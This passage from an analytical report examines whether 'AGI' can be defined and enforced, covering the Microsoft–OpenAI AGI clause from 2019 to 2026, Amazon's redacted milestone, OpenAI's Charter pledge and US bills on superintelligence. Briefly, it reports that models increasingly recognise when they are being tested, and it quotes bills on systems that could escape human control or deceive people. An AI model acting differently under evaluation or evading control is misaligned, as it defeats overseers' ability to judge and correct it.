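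Nadella's objection is a little different. When he criticized "nonsensical benchmark hacking" to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella* (February 2025), he was complaining about companies grading their own work. He proposed a measure they do not control, world economic growth of 10% a year, which Patel calculated would mean roughly an extra $10 trillion of output each year. This would be a good test of whether AI had transformed the economy, but it would be useless for checking one company's denial. A company could finish an AGI system and keep it in a laboratory without affecting growth at all. Growth figures also combine the effects of everybody's technology and arrive long after the work that caused the growth.

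Altman and Nadella both expect AI to become far more powerful. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender also reject the term AGI, but they argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that it does not refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive. In their view, definitions of AGI mostly suit "the economic arrangements" of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. Their best example is the $100 billion profit test, which Microsoft and OpenAI wrote into a contract governing their own commercial rights. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, similarly asks whom the focus on AGI serves.

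Hanna and Bender were writing about companies that promote AGI, but a company that gains from denying it is building AGI has the same incentive, and can choose a definition so demanding that nothing it builds will qualify. The profit test, which comes from one contract, shows that commercial interests can shape a definition, but not that they always do.

The critics could make a stronger argument than they do. Even an inspector who read every document and questioned every employee at Larkspur could not say whether it was building AGI without first choosing a definition. Musser thinks that anyone who now draws a precise line does so only because they have "decided enough is enough", which would make the line a matter of choice.

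A vague term can still have clear cases. A company that makes only chess programs is not building AGI under any of the corporate definitions, and an outsider could confirm its denial. The objection is strongest against developers of large general models, whose denials people most want to check, because their work falls under some definitions and not others.

### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, that dropping the term lets OpenAI avoid regulation while it keeps building more powerful models. He does not accept that Altman was being modest about a difficult concept, and compared him to "a cocaine salesman saying that it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug". He said it was smarter for companies to talk about AGI "in private with their investors".

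Tegmark's account of the motive is plausible but unproven. Goldman suggests instead that GPT-5 had disappointed people and companies wanted to lower the expectations they had raised. The timing fits both explanations. A court could still test part of Tegmark's accusation. If executives still talk about AGI with investors, presentations and emails should show it.

OpenAI still used the term where money was involved. Two months after Altman's interview, it signed a new agreement with Microsoft that made major financial and property rights depend on a declaration of AGI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were meanwhile aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. This goal was also vague, since they said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

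In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause was finished. If he is right, nothing in their contract depends on the word "AGI" any longer, which is roughly what Altman recommended for conversation.

The comparison with cocaine may support the treaty researchers' view more than Tegmark's. Drug laws list cocaine by name, so a dealer gains nothing by arguing about what "drug" means. A law on AI could likewise name particular activities or abilities without mentioning AGI. But "frontier AI research" has nothing like cocaine's chemical formula, which any laboratory can test for.

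### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how precise a definition has to be. A court can judge a claim by what the speaker meant, and an inspector can check it against any measurable limit. The critics want a general definition of AGI before anyone confirms or refutes a claim about it. They can point out how easily official language changes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The government's term could now cover even an ordinary spam filter, so a company that denied building superintelligence would have to explain which meaning it intended.

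A valid test would remove much of the critics' objection, because people could then use a score instead of the term "AGI". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told CNBC that companies should have to declare how their products measure up to "globally agreed metrics". AI Now considers the existing measures mostly "narrow, vague, and self-serving". Scher would use tests only to alert inspectors, who would investigate if a model suddenly improved and its developer had declared nothing that explained it. He doubts that test results can settle much on their own, partly because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

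The lawyers care most about penalties. A false statement under oath can be prosecuted as perjury, and a false statement to investors can breach securities law, but a remark at a conference usually carries no legal risk. On the day of the renaming order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety that Trump called "morally binding". It mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). The accord is about safety controls, but a denial made on the same terms would give a court very little to enforce. Scher also relies on penalties, and guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

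How much outward signs reveal is partly a factual question. Scher thinks researchers usually leave a paper trail because they need to record their ideas and experiments. Large training runs also need a lot of hardware. But he cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. If more of the important work happens at that scale, inspectors will miss more of it, and courts will rely more on emails and witnesses.

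Access to a company's offices, staff and records would help both courts and inspectors, but a court usually sees the documents only after a dispute has begun. Scher would station auditors permanently inside the riskiest organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The White House accord, by contrast, apparently lets companies choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Even permanent auditors would learn little about data centres that a developer had hidden from them, and Scher considers this the hardest problem.

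## Can a contract define AGI? The Microsoft and OpenAI agreements, 2019 to 2026

Two companies can agree on a definition of AGI in a contract and name somebody to apply it, even if nobody else accepts that definition. Microsoft and OpenAI did this in 2019, with a billion dollars at stake and later much more. As OpenAI's partner, Microsoft knew far more about the company's work than most outsiders do, so the two had as good a chance as anyone of writing a definition precise enough to enforce.

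The terms that would change Microsoft's and OpenAI's rights once OpenAI reached AGI became known as the AGI clause. The companies added a new test for AGI in 2023 and a new way of deciding whether OpenAI had reached it in 2025. In April 2026, they stopped tying OpenAI's payments to AGI.

### The 2019 contract

OpenAI needed money for computing power. In July 2019 it announced that it would raise some by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, according to Willison, who traced the contract's AGI clause through the companies' public statements. Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft could sell what OpenAI made before reaching AGI, but its commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI reached AGI.

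The arrangement suited OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit and had promised to make AGI benefit everyone. Investors' returns were capped at a fixed multiple of what they had put in. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board eventually writing investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to working for humanity.

The contract stayed private for nearly seven years. It became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as Field reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

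This is the definition in OpenAI's Charter, except that "systems" has become "a system". The singular seems to have prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights by counting several specialised products, such as a coding tool, a legal tool and a bookkeeping tool, together as AGI. But the two companies could still have disagreed about what counts as one system. A chatbot that passes each request to whichever of a dozen models handles it best could count as one system, because customers use it as a single product, or as twelve.

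The wording is otherwise as vague as the Charter's, but the contract could still function because OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been reached, which would at least give both companies a date. The board alone held that power until October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

The vagueness of the definition was mainly a problem for Microsoft, because OpenAI's board would interpret it, and OpenAI stood to gain if the board decided that a system was AGI. Microsoft could have sued, arguing that no honest director could think the system outperformed people at most valuable work. But the definition was so loose that many directors could have honestly disagreed.

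### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion test

By 2023 Microsoft had much more to lose. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an unsigned digest of the court filings, lists the maximum returns on Microsoft's main investments: $20 billion on the $1 billion it committed in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion in January 2023. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same total, $92 billion, from Microsoft planning documents disclosed at the trial. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2024, Microsoft could have lost its commercial rights with nearly all of that money still to come.

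The 2023 agreement introduced a second test, "sufficient AGI", which the technology news site The Information revealed in December 2024. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors. Microsoft reportedly had to approve the method for deciding whether a system qualified.

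The $100 billion figure makes more sense as protection for an investor than as a measure of intelligence. Microsoft's maximum returns were $92 billion, so Microsoft probably hoped to receive most of the $100 billion itself. Once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay the early investors in full, Microsoft would have had much less to fear from a declaration of AGI. Neither company has explained the figure, so this reading is an inference from the numbers.

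The test can depend on a prediction, although it sounds more exact than the 2019 definition because accountants can measure profit. They can measure only profit a company has already made. Because "ability to generate" also covers future profit, a system could qualify before it had earned anything, if the people applying the test believed that it would.

One of OpenAI's systems could pass or fail the $100 billion profit test depending on the forecast margin. If the system brought in $50 billion of revenue a year and the approved method covered seven years, a 20% margin would give $10 billion of profit a year, or $70 billion in total, and the system would fail. At 40%, the same system would generate $20 billion a year, or $140 billion in total, and pass. The result would depend on the forecasters' guesses about chip prices, wages and what rivals will charge.

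The length of the forecast matters as much as the margin. Without a time limit, almost any profitable product could eventually generate $100 billion; one that made $1 billion a year would take a century. A price war could also halve the expected margin, so a system that counted as AGI might stop counting within days, even if the system itself had not changed.

The parties would also have had to decide how much of the profit to credit to the system. OpenAI sells several models, and its brand, sales staff and contracts also help bring in customers. Some of its revenue would presumably continue if it replaced its best model with its second best. The profit credited to the best model might therefore be anything from the amount lost in that switch to all of OpenAI's profit.

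The threshold may have risen over time. According to Ithildin, the $60 billion limit on Microsoft's 2023 investment was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, which would take it past $100 billion after three increases. If the contract defined sufficient AGI by what investors were due, rather than as a fixed dollar sum, the threshold would have risen with that limit.

News accounts differ on whether the test required actual returns or only a forecast of them, which would have mattered a great deal in a dispute. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the systems as needing to generate the returns, which suggests that the money had to arrive first. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so on that reading AGI was many years off, however capable the models became. Under the wording that Willison quotes, a forecast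 could have met the test much sooner.

The Decoder also presents the profit requirement as an addition to the older definition, whereas Willison's summary treats the ability to make $100 billion as the whole test. A very lucrative advertising system could have counted as AGI if the profit test stood alone, but not if it also had to meet the older definition, because selling advertisements is only a small part of economically valuable work.

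The Sufficient AGI test gave Microsoft some control over a decision that had belonged to OpenAI's board, but neither company was a neutral judge. Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI could have declared AGI too early, and under the new test, Microsoft could have insisted on a method that no system would pass.

### The expert panel

In October 2025, the companies tried a more neutral arrangement, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. At the same time, OpenAI restructured itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion.

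OpenAI (2025) set out what would depend on AGI and what would not:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
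- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer other developers access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)".

Microsoft could also now pursue AGI itself, subject to limits on training compute if it used OpenAI's technology to do so.

The new terms made AGI a less drastic event for Microsoft and began to replace it with fixed dates. Under the original clause, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights altogether if AGI arrived. Now it would keep OpenAI's models for years even if AGI arrived immediately, and its access to research methods would end after 2030 even if AGI had not arrived.

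The announcement gave no final date for the revenue share, so its end depended on the panel. Microsoft's exclusivity was to last "until" AGI, with no mention of verification. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in September, the companies might have disagreed about which month the exclusivity ended. The contract may settle this, but neither company has published it.

Microsoft and OpenAI have said little about the panel. The announcement gives it a single sentence, as TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* noted at the time. They never disclosed who would sit on the panel, how many members it would have, or who would choose and pay them. They also did not say what test the panel would apply, whether it could examine unreleased models, how long it could take, or whether either side could appeal, and they did not promise to publish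 its findings.

The definition was so open that the choice of panel members could have decided the outcome, even if all of them were independent, expert and honest. A panel that agreed with Blaise Agüera y Arcas that AGI has already arrived could have verified a declaration quickly, while one that sided with Joscha Bach might have rejected every model OpenAI had ever made.

The October contract depended on a single declaration of AGI, which The Decoder contrasted with OpenAI's view that AGI arrives gradually. The panel would have had to name a date, because OpenAI would stop paying on a particular day. A panel could reasonably find that a system had become somewhat more like AGI since the spring, but that finding would not settle whether OpenAI still had to pay.

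The panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could have caught a false claim to have AGI but not a false denial. The announcement describes no way for Microsoft or anyone else to ask the panel whether OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it.

Such a denial might have concerned a system that OpenAI kept for its own use. Under the October announcement, Microsoft's rights to "research" would end sooner, and that category includes models meant only for internal use or research. But it excludes a model's weights and architecture, so it is hard to tell what Microsoft could have demanded if OpenAI had built AGI and never released it.

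### What each company stood to gain

OpenAI had a strong reason to declare AGI early. If it owed Microsoft a hypothetical $5 billion a year under the October 2025 terms, it would save $10 billion if the panel verified AGI two years sooner. It could also offer its models through other cloud companies, and Microsoft would lose its right to learn OpenAI's newest methods.

Microsoft had the opposite interest, though its new 27% stake in OpenAI reduced the conflict. As a shareholder, it would benefit from about 27 cents of every dollar that OpenAI no longer had to pay it, so losing $5 billion of revenue would still cost Microsoft about $3.65 billion, ignoring tax.

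OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI. The panel of independent experts might have publicly rejected the claim. Even if the panel had agreed, the declaration would have angered Microsoft, a major shareholder that also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, just after OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A company that announces AGI can also expect a lot of attention from governments.

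OpenAI never formally declared AGI while its payments to Microsoft depended on whether it did. This is better evidence than most corporate statements about AGI, because OpenAI would have profited from a declaration. It suggests that OpenAI's directors did not think they could defend one, though they may instead have thought that a system qualified but that a fight with Microsoft would cost more than it saved.

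Microsoft's scepticism deserves less weight. Satya Nadella may well have been right to dismiss self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025, but OpenAI's board still had the power to declare one, and Microsoft would have lost money if it had.

Field (2025) argued in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that the October deal put OpenAI under new pressure to reach AGI, partly because Microsoft was now competing to build it too. That pressure could make OpenAI work faster, and could also make the people who built a borderline system more likely to see it as AGI.

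### How the companies dropped the link to AGI

The phrase "until AGI" became a practical problem in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to sell some of OpenAI's products through Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until OpenAI reached AGI, so nobody planning a business around the Amazon deal could know when those rights would expire.

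On the day Amazon and OpenAI announced their deal, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own relationship had not changed. The companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). Neither company had published that definition, and the 2019 wording became public only at the trial in May. It is still unclear whether the $100 billion test survived the October 2025 restructuring, which replaced Microsoft's capped returns with ordinary shares. If the contract defined sufficient AGI by those capped returns, the test may no longer have referred to anything.

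The argument continued after the statement. Microsoft considered legal action to enforce its exclusive rights, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal*.

The companies settled the matter on 27 April 2026 with an amended agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud company. The announcement does not contain the term "AGI".

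OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI, but the total was now capped and it could sell wherever it liked. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity and got payments that no declaration could interrupt. Both companies could now estimate the agreement's value without predicting when AGI would arrive, which is a considerable advantage for a company raising money.

Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The wording of the April announcement supports this conclusion for payments and exclusivity. It is less clear what happened to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which the October agreement would have ended when the panel verified AGI. The announcement mentions neither those rights nor the panel, so part of the clause may survive in the unpublished contract, though only until 2030.

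| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
| 2023 | Adds "sufficient AGI", the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft had to approve the method for the profit test | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
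| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI would declare AGI and the expert panel would verify it | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and research rights would end, but the licence to models and products would continue through 2032 |
| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nothing announced, with payments running through 2030 and the licence through 2032 |

When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, his remark had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Brockman may have been sincere, but an OpenAI executive could make that claim with much less risk of a legal dispute with Microsoft than a year earlier.

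### Amazon's $35 billion and the hidden milestone

For a few days in February 2026, another large contract seemed likely to depend on AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on terms still under negotiation. Under these terms, Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange.

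The signed agreement confirms only part of this. Amazon filed a copy with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* describes its terms. Amazon could buy its remaining $35 billion of shares at any time until the end of 2028, but an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event" would force it to buy them all. The definition of a "Mandatory Funding Event" is blacked out.

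Amazon therefore did agree to a stock-listing trigger, but it is unknown whether the hidden milestone was AGI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described it in April as a "technological milestone", which could mean AGI or something much easier to measure. The public copy of Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) carries a note that the omitted information "is not material", which is surprising because the term could cost Amazon $35 billion.

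Sam Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone was something other than AGI, but taken literally, Altman was only denying that new deals would end at AGI. Microsoft's rights did end there, whereas under the reported terms of Amazon's deal, reaching AGI would have triggered payment from Amazon. Altman's statement could therefore have been true whether or not the redacted milestone was AGI.

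A better clue is that Amazon had five business days to buy the shares after a Mandatory Funding Event. Agreeing to that deadline would be reckless unless both companies expected to recognise the event when it happened. The Charter's definition of AGI would have been a poor choice on its own, because they could easily have spent the five days arguing about the meaning of "most". A score on an agreed test or a written certificate would have been more practical, and the companies could have called either one AGI in the contract.

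Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, but this does not show that OpenAI had reached the milestone. After the first $15 billion, Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. Either trigger would have obliged Amazon to buy everything that remained, so the second-quarter purchase was probably voluntary, unless a single forced purchase spanned the end of the quarter. The final payment could also have been voluntary.

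### Why a drug approval makes a better trigger

Companies often make payments depend on uncertain events. A small drug developer might sell a new medicine to a larger company for $100 million now and another $400 million if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it by the end of 2028. The two companies are unlikely to disagree about whether the FDA approved the medicine in time, because the agency announces and dates its decisions. They may still disagree about how good the medicine is, and may end up in court over whether the buyer tried hard enough to get it approved.

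An IPO works in the same way. Under Amazon's agreement, OpenAI would have had to notify Amazon after filing confidentially with the SEC for a listing. Amazon would then have had to pay by a deadline that could be worked out from two dates: four weeks after that notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever was later.

A contract may not need a more precise definition of AGI, since the FDA's own standard is not especially precise. The agency has to judge whether a medicine is safe and effective enough for its purpose, and experts often disagree about that. Contracts can rely on its decisions because it has legal authority, an established way of examining evidence, and no stake in the $400 million, and because it would have made the same decision without the contract.

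The expert panel was an attempt to create something similar for AGI. It would have had no law behind it, no earlier decisions to follow and, as far as the public knows, no agreed test. The two companies setting it up would also have had a financial stake in the result. The panel could still have been useful. Arbitrators routinely settle business disputes under vague contracts, and their decisions bind the parties because the parties agreed in advance to accept them. If the panel had verified AGI, the revenue share would have ended, even if no one outside the two companies was persuaded.

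A contract can therefore define AGI well enough to determine payments, provided that both sides accept whoever makes the decision. That falls well short of establishing that a system is AGI. An investor, regulator or rival who had not agreed to the panel would have no reason to treat its decision as final, and could not check it without seeing the panel's reasoning.

The companies could have made the profit test stricter by requiring $100 billion of audited profit, already earned. An accountant could apply that test, but it would measure OpenAI's business more than its technology. An oil company can earn that much without building advanced AI, and a laboratory could build an extremely capable system but earn nothing because it gave the system away. The April 2026 agreement went further in the same direction by using the end of 2030, a date that is easy to verify but unrelated to AGI.

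The companies may have dropped the link to AGI for commercial reasons rather than because they thought it unenforceable. OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon and Microsoft wanted dependable payments, so both might have preferred fixed dates even if AGI had been as easy to recognise as an IPO. But the vagueness of the term made these aims harder to achieve, since a well-defined milestone would at least have let the companies estimate when Microsoft's rights would end.

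No judge or panel ever had to decide whether one of OpenAI's systems met the contract's definition, so the 2019 wording might have held up. A company that promised in similar words not to build AGI would be making a promise that nobody has yet tried to enforce. Its partners should ask who decides whether it has broken the promise, and whether they can request a decision when the company says nothing.

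## Public pledges and laws that depend on the definition

Microsoft could have sued OpenAI over the AGI clause because the two companies had a contract. OpenAI also made a public promise about AGI in its Charter, the 2018 statement that contains its best-known definition of the term. It said it would stop competing with a careful rival that was about to build AGI first. The attorneys general of two US states have since given the Charter some legal weight, and members of Congress have begun writing "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" into laws and bills.

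### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI said in its Charter that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with no time for safety precautions. It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two would agree on the details at the time, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

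OpenAI did not say who would apply these conditions, what a rival's values had to align with, how much safety work would make it "safety-conscious", or who would estimate its chance of success. Presumably OpenAI would decide all this itself, although it would have a lot to lose if it found that a rival qualified. The two-year trigger is only an example of what the parties might agree to.

A small change in a guess could also decide whether the trigger is met. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters gave a rival a 30% chance of building AGI in each of the next two years, if it had not already done so. The chance of success within two years would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and OpenAI would have to stop. At 29% a year, the chance would be just under 50%, and OpenAI could carry on. Nobody can forecast AGI precisely enough to distinguish 29% from 30%. Whether the definition of AGI includes physical work could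 change the estimate by much more.

A rival could qualify under OpenAI's Charter without ever using the term "AGI", because the Charter defines AGI by what systems can do. But if the rival denied pursuing AGI, OpenAI would have a defensible reason to estimate that the rival's chance of success was low.

OpenAI could also end the promise by claiming that it already has AGI, because the promise covers only a project that comes close "before we do". Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI had arrived was not a formal declaration, but if OpenAI adopted his view, the promise would no longer cover a rival that was still getting close.

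OpenAI has used the promise as evidence of its good intentions. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

OpenAI might also face legal trouble for keeping its promise, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to compete. In June 2026 Representative Latta of Ohio proposed an exemption in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would let companies coordinate, including on delays, if their only purpose was to reduce certain AI security risks. The proposal uses the term "frontier model risks" rather than AGI. It might cover a decision by OpenAI to stop competing, but helping a rival finish its AGI is harder to describe as purely a security measure.

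### Whether the promise still stands

Altman left OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival that was ahead out of the five principles he published in April 2026. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This would apply even if no rival was ahead, but Altman named no trigger and made no commitment to stop competing.

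OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the old promise either. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, with the promise intact. That month, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. In his April statement, Altman promised openness about changes of principle but did not mention the promise to stop and assist, so it is unclear whether he meant to replace it.

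OpenAI set out its latest position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. In it, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The Charter would instead have required OpenAI to stop competing unilaterally.

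By late 2026, OpenAI seems to have replaced the promise in practice without revoking it. There is no public sign that the company ever invoked the promise.

### What OpenAI agreed with Delaware and California

The Charter matters more than most corporate statements of principle because of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. To move its business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

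Both states required the new company to have the same mission as the nonprofit. OpenAI had rewritten that mission several times. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had removed the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the 2024 version was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Taken literally, that sentence does not cover a harmful chatbot that falls short of AGI.

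The attorneys general mostly avoided this problem by writing the safety terms more broadly. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of any model or AI system, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI mentions AGI three times without defining it, once in the background statements and twice in OpenAI's duties. Those duties are to give the safety committee's chair information about the safety of "AI and of Artificial General Intelligence", and to reduce risks to teenagers from both. All AGI is AI, so OpenAI could not escape either duty by arguing that a system was not AGI, and enforcing the agreement would not require anyone to decide whether OpenAI had built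 AGI.

The only definition of AGI comes from the Charter, and the two states describe OpenAI's commitment to the Charter differently. Delaware's announcement says that OpenAI will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, which would give the state's attorney general some basis for arguing that the company must honour the promise to stop and assist. In the California agreement, OpenAI agrees to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use. The company could publish the Charter and still interpret those principles loosely.

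It is also unclear whether OpenAI may edit the Charter. The California Attorney General must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control, or to certain other changes, but edits to the Charter are not among those listed. OpenAI could perhaps redefine AGI in the Charter without giving notice, which would change the meaning of the mission but not its wording. The state could raise the matter at its quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff and could take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the agreement gives rivals and members of the public no such right.

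If a rival came close to AGI, the nonprofit's directors would decide whether OpenAI should step aside. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. Those nine would be in the awkward position of deciding whether a company they also direct should give up its main goal. They would have to ignore the shareholders' interests if the decision counted as a safety issue. It probably should count as one, given the reason OpenAI gave in the Charter, but a director could argue that it was a matter of business strategy.

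### A US law that mentions AGI without defining it

The term AGI has been in US law since 18 December 2025, when the defence authorisation act for 2026 took effect. Section 1535 orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. They must write a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by America's adversaries. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. The officials must therefore assess adversaries' pursuit of AGI without a definition from Congress.

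An earlier bill for a similar committee defined AGI. Senator Mike Rounds introduced it in July 2025, and wtfvote.us' *119-s2604* lists no action after its referral to the Armed Services Committee. A copy on the legislative site Bill Sponsor defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" could have made the definition cover many systems, perhaps including language models already on sale. In December, House and Senate negotiators included the committee in their compromise version of the defence act, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. The section that Congress enacted does not define AGI.

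The omission probably does little harm, because the section instructs the Pentagon and no company can break it. The committee can also study systems that merely approach AGI, so its members need not agree on where AGI begins. A bigger worry may be whether the committee does much. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that it has no dedicated staff or budget. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public material showing that the Pentagon set it up by the 1 April deadline. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the public part may show what the Pentagon means by AGI.

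### Two bills that define superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
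- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially modify or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

A system could meet the second condition without being better than people at anything. Most writers would call such a system AGI and keep "superintelligence" for something far more capable. A company could therefore build what the senators call superintelligence while denying that it was building superintelligence in the usual sense. The third condition is stricter, but lawyers could dispute the meaning of "potentially" and "plausibly".

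Little in the bill depends on the definition. The Department of Energy would help Congress assess whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would draw up options, including nationalisation, in case that seemed likely. Companies' duties would depend instead on whether they used more than 10^26 operations to train a system. A developer above that threshold would have to take part in government testing and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. It could not release the system until it complied, and the penalty for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day.

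The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026, proposing to ban superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines it as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also qualify. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

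Under the summary's wording, a ban on superintelligence would also ban AGI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe a higher standard, under which the ban would cover only systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The reporters may have paraphrased loosely, or the sponsors may have changed the text after publishing their summary. The difference would matter a great deal to a developer whose model matched people at most tasks but surpassed them at few.

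The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people. Unless the sponsors defined this narrowly, the ban might cover chatbots that millions of people already use.

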